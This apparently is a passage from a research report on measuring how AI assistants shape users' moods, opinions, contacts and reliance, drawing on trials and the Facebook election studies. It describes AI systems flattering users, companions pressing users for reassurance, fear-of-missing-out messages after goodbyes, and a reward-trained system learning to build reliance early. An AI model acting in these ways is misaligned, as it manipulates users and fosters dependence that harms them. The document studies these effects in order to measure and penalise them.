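The other part concerned measurement, and here the critics have the better case. One of them, Grohol, quoted by BuzzFeed News, complained that the researchers inferred moods from the text of posts and never gave users a mood questionnaire. *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window Into…* (Kross, Verduyn and colleagues, 2019) later tested that inference in four studies. Young adults reported how they felt several times a day, and their reports neither predicted the emotion words in their Facebook posts nor were predicted by them. Large samples don't solve the problem. In simulations with increasing numbers of observations, a significant relationship appeared, but in three of six models it ran in the wrong direction. Human judges' ratings of the same posts did predict how people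 felt.

The Facebook experiment is therefore good evidence that the tone of a feed changes how people write, but weak evidence that it changes how they feel, because someone whose friends seem gloomy may hold back a cheerful post out of tact. Studies of an assistant's effect on mood should ask people how they feel, or have judges rate whole messages, before trusting any automatic score.

### Randomising every prompt

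An ordinary experiment assigns each person to a group once and estimates an average effect. A micro-randomised trial randomises each person at every point where a prompt could be sent. Because mood and time of day vary across these points, the trial can estimate how a prompt's effect changes with them.

*Assessing Real-Time Moderation for Developing Adaptive Mobile Health Interventions for Medical Interns* (NeCamp, Sen and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial with 1,565 doctors in their first year of hospital training. Each week for 26 weeks, an app randomly assigned every intern to notifications about mood, physical activity or sleep, or to no notifications. In a notification week, the app had a 50% chance of sending one each day, so an intern received 3.5 on average. Interns rated their mood once a day. Many of the 40,690 randomised weeks had missing data, which the researchers filled in statistically.

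They fitted a model in which a week's mood depends on the previous week's mood M, on whether notifications went out, and on the product of the two. The effect of notifications is then

effect = b₀ + b₁M

The estimate of b₁ was −0.052, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.081 to −0.023. A week of notifications raised mood by 0.19 points for an intern whose mood had averaged 3, and lowered it by 0.12 points for one whose mood had averaged 9. The estimated effect is zero at an average mood a little below 7. At the interns' average mood of 7.21, it is about −0.03. An ordinary experiment would have produced roughly the same estimate, and a designer might have concluded that the notifications did nothing.

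People who have had a bad week tend to have a better one next, with or without an app. The trial accounts for this by comparing notification weeks with other weeks that followed the same mood. But it didn't randomise mood, and interns in low spirits may also have been working nights. Although the figures show how notifications affect interns in low spirits, some of the difference in effect between them and other interns may be due to night work.

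Activity and sleep followed the same pattern. Notifications about activity added 165 steps a day for interns who had been walking 5,625 and reduced the count by 60 for those who had been walking 12,100, though this result depended on how the researchers filled in missing data. Notifications about sleep added 8 minutes a night after weeks when interns slept five hours a night and reduced sleep by 5 minutes after weeks when they slept eight. A more flexible analysis suggested that the effects on steps and sleep after good weeks were close to zero rather than negative. All the effects were small, and the notifications made no difference to long-term mental health. Fixed characteristics such as gender and a history of depression only weakly predicted the effect of notifications, so designers can't use a list of vulnerable groups in place of a measure of current mood.

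This trial sent every notification at 3 p.m., so it measured effects by state but not by hour. A trial can measure both by randomising at several times of day, as in the HeartSteps trial described in *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*. Over 42 days, an app randomised up to five times a day whether to send each of 37 adults a suggestion to take a short walk, for up to 210 randomisations per person. It sent nothing when the person was unavailable, for instance when they were already walking. NeCamp and colleagues cite another such trial, in which notifications asking people to record their behaviour worked better in the middle of the day and at weekends.

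An assistant's designers could run the same kind of trial on notifications. At each possible sending time, they would record the hour, the user's latest mood rating, whether the user was available, whether a notification went out and the probability of sending it. A few hours later, the user would rate whatever the notification promotes. For each hour and mood, the average difference in ratings between times with and without a notification is the effect that the model should have predicted.

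The recorded probability matters if the scheduler is more likely to notify some users than others. Suppose there are 100 low-spirited users and 100 calm ones, and the scheduler notifies 80 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second. A plain comparison of notified and unnotified users would mix the notification's effect with the effect of being in low spirits. Weighting each user by the inverse of the probability of what happened to them counts the 80 notified low-spirited users as 100 and the 20 notified calm users as 100, which restores the balance. If the scheduler never notifies calm users, no weighting can recover the notification's effect on them.

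These trials measure what happens soon after a prompt much better than what happens over months. In the trial planned in *Testing the Effects of App-Based Motivational Messages on Physical Activity*, the main outcome is the number of steps in the 180 minutes after each random decision. The trial has no control group, so the researchers can only assess long-term change by comparing each patient's total in one phase with the total in the next. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* describes a year-long successor to HeartSteps that also has no control group. Estimating a penalty on lasting preference change would require another group that receives no prompts for the whole period.

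### Assistants that speak first

NeCamp and colleagues distinguish "pull" interventions, which users ask for, from "push" interventions, which arrive unprompted. A chat assistant that only answers questions is a pull system. Once it sends notifications or opens conversations, it also decides whether and when to make contact. It has to guess the user's mood before they reply, using earlier conversations, the hour or the length of the user's silence.

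The reward can easily overstate a notification's effect. Suppose 60 per cent of the users who receive a notification return that day. A team might credit the notification with all of them, but if 55 per cent of a randomly chosen group without one also return, it brought back only 5 per cent of recipients. The analysis also has to include everyone to whom the system sent a notification, whether or not they opened it, because opening is not randomised and people who open a message at one in the morning differ from those who sleep through it.

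A trial's results also hold only for roughly the number of prompts it sent. The researchers sent the interns three or four a week to avoid fatigue, and an assistant that contacts people several times a day could affect their mood quite differently. To find out, researchers would have to randomise the number of prompts as well as their timing.

Modelling such effects for individuals takes a lot of data. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* (2025) used data from the year-long HeartSteps trial to model how app use and walking affect each other in ten participants, selected for having less than 40 per cent of key measures missing and enough variation within each day. An assistant with millions of users would have more people to choose from, but those who regularly answer mood questions for a year may not resemble the rest.

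Health apps are also a favourable case because they are designed to get users to walk or sleep more, whereas a companion app's notification may be designed only to bring the user back. Such a notification could easily use the fear-of-missing-out line. For example, an assistant could tell a user who said goodbye last night that it had forgotten to mention something. The goodbye experiments suggest that many people would open the chat to find out what it was, but they tested the line only inside a conversation. Finding out whether months of such messages build dependence would need a longer trial.

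### Measuring mood without a tool for exploiting it

One objection to measuring these effects is that a company could use a table of how strongly a message works in each mood to learn when its users are easiest to influence. NeCamp and colleagues recommend that an app for raising mood send notifications only after weeks in which a user's mood averaged below 7. A sales team could apply the same rule to advertisements for loans, using the results of a trial meant to protect users.

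But an assistant doesn't need the table. If low-spirited users buy more, training on purchases will favour messages that work on them, even if nobody labels moods. The assistant can infer their mood from how they write, as described in the inventory of channels. Refusing to measure mood therefore wouldn't remove the influence, but it would remove the means of penalising it.

This reply is sound as far as it goes, but it assumes that the company keeps the measurements away from the system it is measuring. Several precautions would help:

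- Ask a panel of volunteers about their mood, instead of inferring a score for every user. Of the 5,233 future interns whom the researchers invited, 2,134 agreed to take part, which is enough for a large trial, although volunteers may differ from everyone else.
- Use the panel's answers to compute the penalty and to check its predictions, and keep them out of the assistant's inputs and the scheduler's.
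- Store only the estimated effects for groups of users once the analysis is done, and delete the individual ratings.

To avoid a penalty that is larger for low-spirited users, the assistant still has to learn to recognise them. A developer who later reversed the sign of the penalty would have a system trained to find people when they are most vulnerable, so access to the penalty needs as much protection as the mood data.

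The penalty must also allow for mood changes that people welcome. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that talking to an AI companion reduces loneliness, mainly because people feel heard. Penalizing every mood change would discourage an assistant from comforting someone. It makes more sense to penalize the extra influence on a user's choices that comes from their low mood. In the subscription example, that is 4 points, the difference between 5 and 1.

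Mood ratings will have gaps, because people who feel worst may be the least likely to answer. Judges could rate mood from a sample of transcripts from the days when volunteers didn't answer, after checking their ratings against volunteers' own on days when they did. Some cases don't require measuring mood, such as when an assistant answers every goodbye with a short goodbye, whether or not the user is lonely.

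## Measuring effects on other people and outside the platform

In the notification trials, the app could ask everyone whose mood mattered how they felt. It can't do that for two of the channels in the inventory. A spillover is an effect on someone who did not interact with the system, such as a user's sister who receives a message the assistant drafted. An off-platform effect is a change in what the user buys, reads, votes for or says elsewhere. The logs contain the assistant's drafts and advice but not their results. The sister has no row in the training data, so the preference-dynamics model predicts nothing about her and the penalty treats her as unaffected.

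### How spillover spoils an A/B test

Spillover also distorts the experiments that designers use to measure the direct effect on users. An A/B test gives a new version of a product to a random half of users, leaves the rest on the old one and compares the two groups. The comparison assumes that one person's version does not affect anyone else.

Suppose a new version of the assistant speaks warmly of high-protein diets, and using it raises a person's rating of such diets by 4 points out of 100. People also influence each other's ratings by cooking for each other and talking about food. A person whose contacts all use the new version gains another 4 points this way, and a person with half as many such contacts gains 2.

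In an A/B test, about half of each user's contacts have the new version. Users who have it gain 4 points directly and 2 from their contacts, while users on the old version gain 2 from their contacts. The company would report the 4-point difference as the effect, but each user gains 8 points once everyone has the new version. A bigger test would only estimate the wrong figure more precisely, because the contacts' influence reaches both groups and cancels out in the comparison, as shared framing does when both groups use the same app.

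A/B tests can also overstate an effect. An assistant that writes better job applications wins its users interviews partly at the expense of other applicants. If some of those applicants are in the control group, the difference between the groups includes both the users' gain and the control group's loss, so it is larger than the effect of giving everyone the assistant.

### Randomising in two stages

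Two-stage randomisation measures spillover by varying how many of the people around someone have the new version:

1. Divide users into clusters whose members influence each other much more than they influence outsiders, such as towns, schools or workplaces.
2. Randomly assign each cluster a share of users who will get the new version, such as none, a quarter or three quarters.
3. Within each cluster, choose at random which users make up that share.
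4. Survey people in every cluster, including those on the old version and, if possible, people who don't use the assistant at all.

Suppose the company does this in 60 towns, 20 at each share. For simplicity, everyone's contacts are users in the same town, and a popular television series raises everybody's rating of the diet by 1 point during the trial. The average rises are then:

| Share of the town with the new version | People with the new version | People with the old version | Whole town |
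|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | 1 |
| A quarter | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Three quarters | 8 | 4 | 7 |

The direct effect is the difference between people on the new and old versions in the same towns. It is 4 points whether a quarter or three quarters of users have the new version, and it is all an A/B test would measure. Comparing people on the old version across towns gives the spillover, which is 1 point at the lower share and 3 points at the higher. Comparing whole towns gives the overall effect of releasing the new version to that share of users, which is 2 points and 6 points respectively. The spillover grows in proportion to the share, so a full release would probably raise ratings by 8 points. Releasing the new version to everyone in a few towns would test this extrapolation.

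The method underestimates the spillover if influence crosses between clusters, because ratings also rise among people in the untreated towns who have friends elsewhere using the new version. It also needs many clusters, since people in the same town resemble each other. With m people surveyed per town, comparing towns takes about 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many people as comparing individuals, where ρ is the proportion of the variation in ratings that lies between towns. With 100 people per town and ρ at only 0.02, that is nearly three times as many.

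Households can serve as very small clusters. The company gives the new version to one randomly chosen member of some two-person households and to neither member of others, then surveys people in both groups who didn't get it. This misses effects on friends and colleagues, but the company doesn't need data on who knows whom.

Each additional user of the new version moves their own rating by 4 points and their contacts' ratings by 4 points in total, so a penalty based on the A/B test would count only half of the change. Doubling the weight λ would correct the penalty for diets, but not for messages with a different ratio of spillover to direct effect. A draft to an estranged sister, for example, may hardly change the user's own preferences.

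### A voting message on Facebook

*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) is the best-known measurement of spillover on a platform. It covered every adult in the United States who opened Facebook on 2 November 2010, the day of the congressional elections. About 60 million saw a message at the top of their feed encouraging them to vote. It included a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button, a count of people who had clicked it and pictures of up to six friends who had done so. A random group of 611,044 saw the same message without the pictures, and another 613,096 saw no message.

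Facebook had no record of who voted, so the researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. People who saw the message with friends' faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw no message. The message without faces had no effect on turnout, although nearly 18 per cent of the people who saw it clicked "I Voted". Judging the message by clicks would therefore have been misleading.

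To measure spillover, the researchers compared the friends of people who had seen the message with the friends of people who had seen no message. They counted the fifth of friendships with the most interaction on the site as close, about ten per user. For each close friend who saw the message, a person was 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote. The researchers found no evidence that other friends affected turnout, though those friends did slightly affect clicks on the button. They estimate that the message brought out about 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through close friends.

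Ordinary significance tests would be unreliable because friends share friends and their behaviour is not independent. The researchers therefore kept the friendship network fixed, randomly shuffled who had seen which message, and recalculated the effect many times. In 95 per cent of the shuffles, the effect was between −0.181 and 0.174. The observed effect, 0.224, is slightly above that range.

The total also depends on the assumption that the first close friend to see the message matters as much as the tenth. About 98 per cent of users saw the message with faces, so a person with ten close friends would typically have had nine or ten who saw it, and almost nobody would have had none. We can therefore estimate from the data what one more or one fewer such friend does only near that level. A two-stage design, in which some clusters received no message, would have tested the assumption directly.

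### The same experiment in 2012

*Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) describes a repeat of the experiment at the 2012 presidential election, run by several of the same researchers. This time they separated the banner at the top of the page from posts in the feed about friends who had voted. They matched 15.1 million users to voting records from 13 states.

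| | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect on turnout (percentage points) | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Effect per close friend who saw the message | 0.224 | 0.10 |
| Close friends per person | about 10 | about 5 |
| Estimated extra voters, direct | 60,000 | 90,000 |
| Estimated extra voters, through close friends | 280,000 | 180,000 |

Comparing turnout in 2012 gave a direct effect of 0.17 points, which could have been chance. The estimate rose to 0.24 points and became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for whether people had voted in 2010. The spillover to friends again lay outside the range that shuffling produced, with 99 per cent of shuffles between −0.09 and 0.07. This spillover came entirely from the banner, and posts in the feed had almost no effect on friends.

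Jones and colleagues also faced a problem that can arise in any test of notifications. Users assigned to the banner could also receive a push notification on their phones, which led some to open Facebook when they otherwise wouldn't have. If the analysis had included only people who logged in, as in 2010, the groups being compared would have contained different kinds of people. The 2012 analysis therefore includes everyone matched to a voting record, even those who never saw the message.

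In both experiments, close friends passed on an effect that was probably larger in total than the direct one. The size of that effect is much less certain, and a repeat by an overlapping team on the same platform is weaker support than an independent one. The researchers cannot say how the influence travelled, but they think it plausible that some of it happened face to face, where no platform could have recorded it.

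### Paying people to leave

Researchers can also measure a platform's influence by paying some people to stop using it. The result includes effects through channels nobody has listed, because leaving removes them all at once. It also includes changes in the rest of a person's life, if the researchers ask about them.

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020), participants deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They spent less time online and more time watching television alone and socialising with family and friends. They knew less about the news, held less polarised political views and reported higher well-being. Many also used Facebook less after the experiment ended, so the break changed what they wanted from it.

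Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) ran a later, larger study at the 2020 presidential election, reported in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. On each platform, they paid a random 27 per cent of these users $150 to stay off for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. This gave the two payment groups a similar experience of taking part, but the comparison between them would miss any lasting effect of the first week.

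The table gives the main results in standard deviations (SD). The emotional results come from a companion paper by Allcott and colleagues (2025). For scale, college graduates scored about half an SD higher on news knowledge than other people.

| Outcome of leaving | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Time on other social apps | About 10 more minutes a day | About 8 more minutes a day |
| Overall political knowledge | −0.033, not significant | No significant change |
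| Political participation | −0.167 | −0.090 |
| Dislike of the other party relative to one's own | −0.031, not significant | −0.030, not significant |
| Polarisation on issues | No significant change | No significant change |
| Turnout | No significant change | No significant change |
| Happiness, depression and anxiety combined | 0.060 better | 0.041 better |

Participation fell mostly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer petitions online. People who left Facebook knew less about recent news, by 0.098 standard deviations, but they may also have believed fewer false stories, so their overall knowledge changed little. The result on false stories was not significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested. According to the US magazine Reason (2025), the same adjustment also makes the Instagram result on emotional state insignificant.

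People who left Facebook were slightly less likely to report voting for Donald Trump. The effect narrowly missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance, so the result doesn't establish whether it was real or due to chance. If real, it would be large enough to matter in a close election.

The 2018 study found a reduction of 0.10 standard deviations in polarisation on issues, whereas the 2020 study rules out an effect larger than 0.04 in either direction. Allcott and colleagues suggest that the results differ because people get more political information from other sources during a presidential election, or because of the particular issues in the survey. The result on dislike of the other party is less conclusive, with a 95 per cent interval for Facebook that runs from a fall of 0.062 to no change. This dislike has grown by about 0.021 a year in the United States since 1978, so five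 weeks away from Facebook could have undone as much as three years of growth.

### What leaving alone cannot measure

In the diet example, a person who gave up the new version while all their contacts kept it would lose the 4 points of direct effect but still gain 4 from their contacts, so the experiment would measure half the assistant's influence. The Facebook and Instagram studies have the same limit, because the people who left still lived among people who stayed. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that closing a platform for everyone could also change how people get information and what the news media cover.

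Counting effects on people who don't use a product can reverse a conclusion about whether people benefit from it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, used experiments with college students to estimate how much TikTok and Instagram were worth to their users. By the standard measure, which takes everyone else's use as given, both platforms made users better off. After accounting for the cost that a popular platform imposes on people who don't use it, the paper found that both made users worse off, and that large shares of active users preferred that the platform didn't exist. A student who would be worse off quitting Instagram alone may still be better off if the whole year group quits.

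The result also depends on what people do instead of using the platform. Participants who left Facebook put about a quarter of the time they saved into Instagram, other social apps and news apps. The rest went to other apps and activities that the researchers didn't observe. If an experiment paid people to stop using an assistant for a month, some would switch to a rival chatbot, and a small difference between the groups might mean only that the two products influence people in similar ways.

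Five weeks is also short compared with the years that most users had already spent on the platforms. According to *Facebook went away. Political divides didn't budge*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), Gentzkow thinks the platforms may have contributed to polarisation in the past, even if using them just before the election had little effect. Views that formed over ten years may not fade in five weeks, so the experiment measures only the influence that ends when people stop using the platforms, which may be much less than the influence that has built up.

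### Second-hand influence from chatbots

The chatbot experiments on framing and goodbyes questioned only the people who chatted, so they didn't measure whether participants repeated the argument to anyone else. The voting experiments are a poor guide to how often this happens, because Facebook's message showed friends' faces and let people tell their friends they had voted, whereas a conversation with an assistant is normally private until the user mentions it.

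Some of the assistant's words reach other people without a user retelling them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI systems write a growing share of social media posts and that users summon them into public political debates. Reading such a reply leaves no conversation in the assistant's logs, and the reader may not have an account.

In one field experiment, *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured what people did outside the chat. They worked with seven large communities on Reddit, a discussion site, and invited people whose comments moderators had removed as toxic to talk to a chatbot that encouraged better behaviour. The 893 participants included a control group who agreed to take part but did not chat. About a fifth of the participants reflected on their behaviour to some degree, and some expressed remorse. But over the following month, the chatbot group's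 toxic posting did not differ significantly from the control group's.

Someone who looked only at the conversation logs would have overestimated the experiment's success. The result shows that a designer can't use what people write to an assistant as a substitute for measuring what they do afterwards. It doesn't prove that chatbots can't change behaviour, since the participants joined in 2023 and 2024, when the models were weaker, and the effect of one conversation may be too small to detect in a sample of this size.

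To find out what users pass on, a company could have half of a group of volunteers talk to its AI about, say, a proposed local tax, and ask every volunteer to name two people they often talk to. Two weeks later, it would ask those contacts, with their consent, for their views on several local issues, including the tax. Any difference between the two groups' contacts would be second-hand influence. The company should ask within weeks, because in Hackenburg and colleagues' earlier study more than half of the effect of a persuasive conversation had disappeared after a month. The effect on contacts is also likely to be small. If a conversation moves a volunteer by 10 points and a contact picks up a tenth of that, detecting the 1-point difference takes about 6,400 contacts per group, assuming ratings have a standard deviation of 20.

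Testing users individually can miss harm to a group that shares one assistant. Suppose five colleagues each judge a proposal correctly 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote will then be right about 84 per cent of the time. If all five instead adopt the opinion of an assistant that is right 75 per cent of the time, each person's accuracy rises, but the vote's accuracy falls to 75 per cent. To detect this loss, researchers would have to randomise whole teams and score their joint decisions.

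Opinions and writing can also converge without any change in the average. Suppose one user rates a policy at 30 and another at 70, and the assistant moves both to 50. The average is still 50, so an A/B test that compares averages finds no effect. A penalty calculated for each user would count both moves if its model predicted them, but it would miss moves caused by the assistant's usual tone or the arguments it uses most if the model left those out. Designers can look for convergence by comparing how widely opinions vary in towns with and without the assistant, or how similar people's essays are to each other. People should write these essays without the assistant, because otherwise the comparison measures the assistant's style.

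### What a company can lawfully collect

The election studies show how much researchers can learn with participants' consent. Allcott and colleagues surveyed participants before and after, and matched them to state voting records, public campaign donation records, and data from Facebook and Instagram. For an extra payment, participants could let the researchers track their use of news and social media apps directly. Of the 19,857 people in the Facebook study, 5,691 agreed.

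A company could collect similar data about an assistant's users:

| Source | What it adds | What stays unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated surveys of users | Opinions, purchases, time spent with other people | Whatever people forget or misreport |
| Surveys of contacts who agree | Second-hand influence | Contacts who decline or whom the user doesn't name |
| Matched public records | Whether a person voted or gave to a campaign | How they voted, and people whose records don't match |
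| Tracking that users opt into | Time on other apps and sites | Conversations in person, and untracked devices |
| Data that users donate | Purchases, posts and viewing history from other services | Whatever they delete or leave out first |

The law differs between countries, so a company needs legal advice for each one. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation treats data about political opinions and health as special categories, which a company can generally use only with explicit consent or under a limited set of exceptions. The regulation also gives people the right to a portable copy of much of the data they provided to a service, so a volunteer can download their history from a shop or a video site and donate it to the study.

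Consent is harder to get when measuring spillover, because the affected people haven't agreed to anything. A user can share their own messages but can't consent for the sister who replied to them. The safest approach is to ask contacts directly, tell them in general terms what the study is about, and store nothing about those who refuse. This leaves out a sister who has stopped speaking to the user, though she may be the person the assistant affected most. If the company can estimate spillover from town-wide averages, it doesn't need to identify anyone's contacts.

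Volunteers also differ from other users. Facebook invited 10.6 million users to the 2020 study, and fewer than one in 500 ended up in the final sample, which was more liberal and more politically engaged than Facebook's users as a whole. The researchers corrected for such differences by giving some participants more weight than others, but weighting can't correct for differences that nobody measured, such as how willing people are to go six weeks without Facebook or how much they confide in a chatbot.

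## Measuring reliance on the assistant

Reliance is how much a user depends on the assistant for information, decisions or emotional support. Companies often use satisfaction and frequency of use, which they already record, as proxies for it, but reliance differs from both. A programmer who asks for help forty times a day but could go back to the manuals tomorrow relies on the assistant very little. Someone who opens it once each evening, and can't answer a friend's message until it has approved the reply, relies on it heavily and may not even enjoy using it.

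### Scales for reliance

Researchers mostly measure the emotional side of reliance with questionnaires. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used two in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, both scored from 1 to 5. The first, the "craving" part of the Affective Dependence Scale, covers distress at separation and the feeling of needing the other party. Psychologists wrote it about relationships between people, and Fang and colleagues reworded it to refer to a chatbot. The second, the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, covers excessive, compulsive use that damages other parts of a person's life.

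Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, measured reliance more directly by asking whether people wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, acted on its advice or used information it gave them. They measured separation distress, the sadness people felt when conversations ended, as a separate item.

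Researchers can also measure reliance from transcripts. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had an AI model grade conversations from "none" to "severe" for several qualities. On their reliance scale, habitual checking is mild, difficulty functioning without the AI is moderate, and writing that one can't get through the day without it is severe. A separate scale for treating the AI as an authority runs from "you're the expert on this" to complete submission.

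Researchers can also measure deference to advice from behaviour, without asking people how they feel. A person gives an estimate, sees the advice and gives a second estimate. The weight of advice is the change in the person's estimate divided by the gap between the first estimate and the advice. Someone who values a used car at £4,000, hears £6,000 from the assistant and settles on £5,500 has a weight of 0.75.

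### Why reliance is more than another channel

Framing and timing act on one message at a time. Reliance is a state that can build up over months, and it may make every other channel stronger, because a dependent user checks fewer claims and asks fewer other people. A simple model of this has two lines:

mₜ = m₀(1 + k·rₜ)

rₜ₊₁ = rₜ + g(1 − rₜ)

rₜ is the user's reliance in week t, from 0 for none to 1 for complete, and mₜ is how far one message moves the user's opinion. One message moves a new user's opinion by m₀, and k sets how much complete reliance adds to m₀. Each week, the user covers a share g of the remaining distance to complete reliance.

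Suppose a message moves a new user by 0.02 points out of 100, the user reads 25 such messages a week, k is 2 and g is 0.1.

| Week | Reliance | Shift per message | Shift that week | Total shift so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.031 | 0.77 | 2.56 |
| 8 | 0.52 | 0.041 | 1.02 | 6.30 |
| 12 | 0.69 | 0.047 | 1.19 | 10.82 |

A preference-dynamics model fitted to new users would predict a shift of 6 points after twelve weeks, so it would miss almost half of the actual shift. Under the formula, a system trained on long-run reward also has an incentive to build reliance early. A message such as "you can tell me anything" changes no opinion when it arrives, so it incurs no penalty, but it makes later messages more effective.

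All the numbers are invented, and the total ignores the fading that Hackenburg and colleagues found after single conversations. Some experimental evidence suggests that attachment grows with use, at least over a month. The multiplication is mostly an assumption, supported so far only by correlations.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Fang and colleagues enrolled 2,539 adults in the United States and asked them to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to talk about anything they liked, prescribed personal topics such as what they were grateful for, or prescribed impersonal topics such as history. The results cover the 981 people who completed the study.

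The table gives the main estimates in points on each scale. The voice columns compare people who spent the same time with the chatbot.

| Outcome (scale) | Neutral voice against text | Engaging voice against text | One standard deviation more daily time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | −0.07 | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.04 |
| Loneliness (1–4) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
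| Socialising with people (0–5) | Not significant | +0.03, not significant | −0.05 |

Text users became slightly more dependent than voice users, which surprised researchers who had expected a human-sounding voice to be riskier. Voice's advantage disappeared among people who talked for longer. Among heavy users, those with the neutral voice socialised less and showed more problematic use than those using text. All the effects are small, and the average dependence score after the first week was only 1.45.

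The researchers randomised the voice and the topic but not the time people spent, which weakens the comparison of text with voice. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, neutral-voice users 5.56 and engaging-voice users 6.16. Someone who spent six minutes a day on text was therefore unusually keen for that group, while six minutes was ordinary with the engaging voice. Comparing people who spent equal time means comparing keen text users with average voice users, which could make text look worse even if it did no harm. Comparing the groups without adjusting for time would avoid this.

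The link between heavy use and dependence is only a correlation. The companion paper, described below, reports that people who socialised less at the start went on to use the chatbot slightly more, so isolation may lead to some of the use. To test whether heavy use causes dependence, researchers would have to randomise how long people use the chatbot, for example by capping one group at five minutes a day and asking another to use it for twenty.

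Two other features of the design could hide an effect. The study took its baseline for dependence at the end of the first week, so the analysis leaves out any dependence people formed before then. It also had no group without a chatbot. On average, people became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the month, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season might explain both changes.

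### Heavy users on the platform

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), the companion study, was a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations to look for signs such as loneliness, dependence and affection. They also collected 4,076 survey responses and followed about 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode for up to three months.

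Most of these heavy users almost never triggered most of the classifiers. Signs of emotional use were concentrated in the top tenth, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Over time, the rate stayed level or fell for most people and rose for a small minority. The trial found a similar pattern, in which dependence and problematic use increased significantly among those who spent the most time using the assistant.

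An average can hide the effect a designer most needs to find. If one user in ten becomes more dependent by a full point on the five-point scale and the others don't change, the average rises by only 0.1. Designers should compute a penalty on reliance for each user and check the upper end of the distribution.

Phang and colleagues also show how logs can mislead. In ordinary use, most classifiers fired 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text ones. When the trial assigned people to voice or text at random, they found no clear evidence that voice made users more emotional. They conclude that people who want emotional conversations tend to choose voice. A company that relied on its logs might have redesigned the voice without reducing dependence.

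### Warmth and flattery

Kirk and colleagues come closest to showing that attachment builds up. They altered the internal activations of Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to these versions for conversations of five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

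At the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Attachment did not fade in the same way. Across the month, separation distress was 6 points higher with the warm versions and reliance was 2.7 points higher. Users did not find the warm versions more helpful, and the month of use did not detectably improve their psychological or social health. Thumbs-up ratings would have reflected the declining enjoyment but not the attachment.

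Separation distress rose by 1.9 points a week on average, but the rise came from the final week, when people were about to lose the model, so it may reflect the approaching end more than a steady build-up. In the first week, reliance was 7.2 points higher among people who discussed emotional topics than among those who discussed politics. By the fourth week the gap was 10.1 points, which is a clearer sign of accumulation. Even that gap could partly reflect the subject, since people have more use for advice about their own lives than about government policy.

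Flattery may also bring people back to an assistant. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time. The version of GPT-4o they tested predates the 2025 update that users criticised as too flattering.

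In an experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Those who talked to a flattering chatbot were afterwards about 1 point more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they had been right, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions.

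The title claims more than the experiment can support, because one conversation and a stated intention to return are not dependence. The experiment also compared the flattering chatbot with one instructed to treat the user's conduct as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so the difference combines the appeal of flattery with the unpleasantness of being condemned. A third chatbot that asked questions and gave no verdict would separate these effects.

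Companions that express needs of their own may also build reliance. In interviews reported in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users described feeling responsible for an AI companion's emotions. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love. Some users came to rely on these relationships more, which may have kept them from seeking support elsewhere. The pressure to meet a companion's needs can continue throughout the relationship, whereas the tactics De Freitas and colleagues studied appear when users say goodbye.

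### Deferring to AI in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues, who got most of their data from Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with its Claude assistant during one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might lead users to form false beliefs, adopt the AI's moral judgments, or act against their own values. Severe cases of each occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were moderate or severe cases of at least one of the three.

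The most common pattern of delegated action was complete scripting, in which the AI wrote a message to a partner or relative and the user appeared to send it unchanged. In one group of about 50 cases, users sent such messages and many then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Conversations graded higher for reliance more often showed potential for this kind of harm, and more often showed signs that it had happened. The formula predicts this pattern, but the pattern is only weak evidence for the formula. A person in a crisis may both rely on the assistant and make decisions they regret, without either causing the other. The same AI model also graded both reliance and harm from the same transcript, so a remark like "tell me what to do" could raise both grades. The researchers saw only single conversations, so they couldn't follow anyone's reliance over time.

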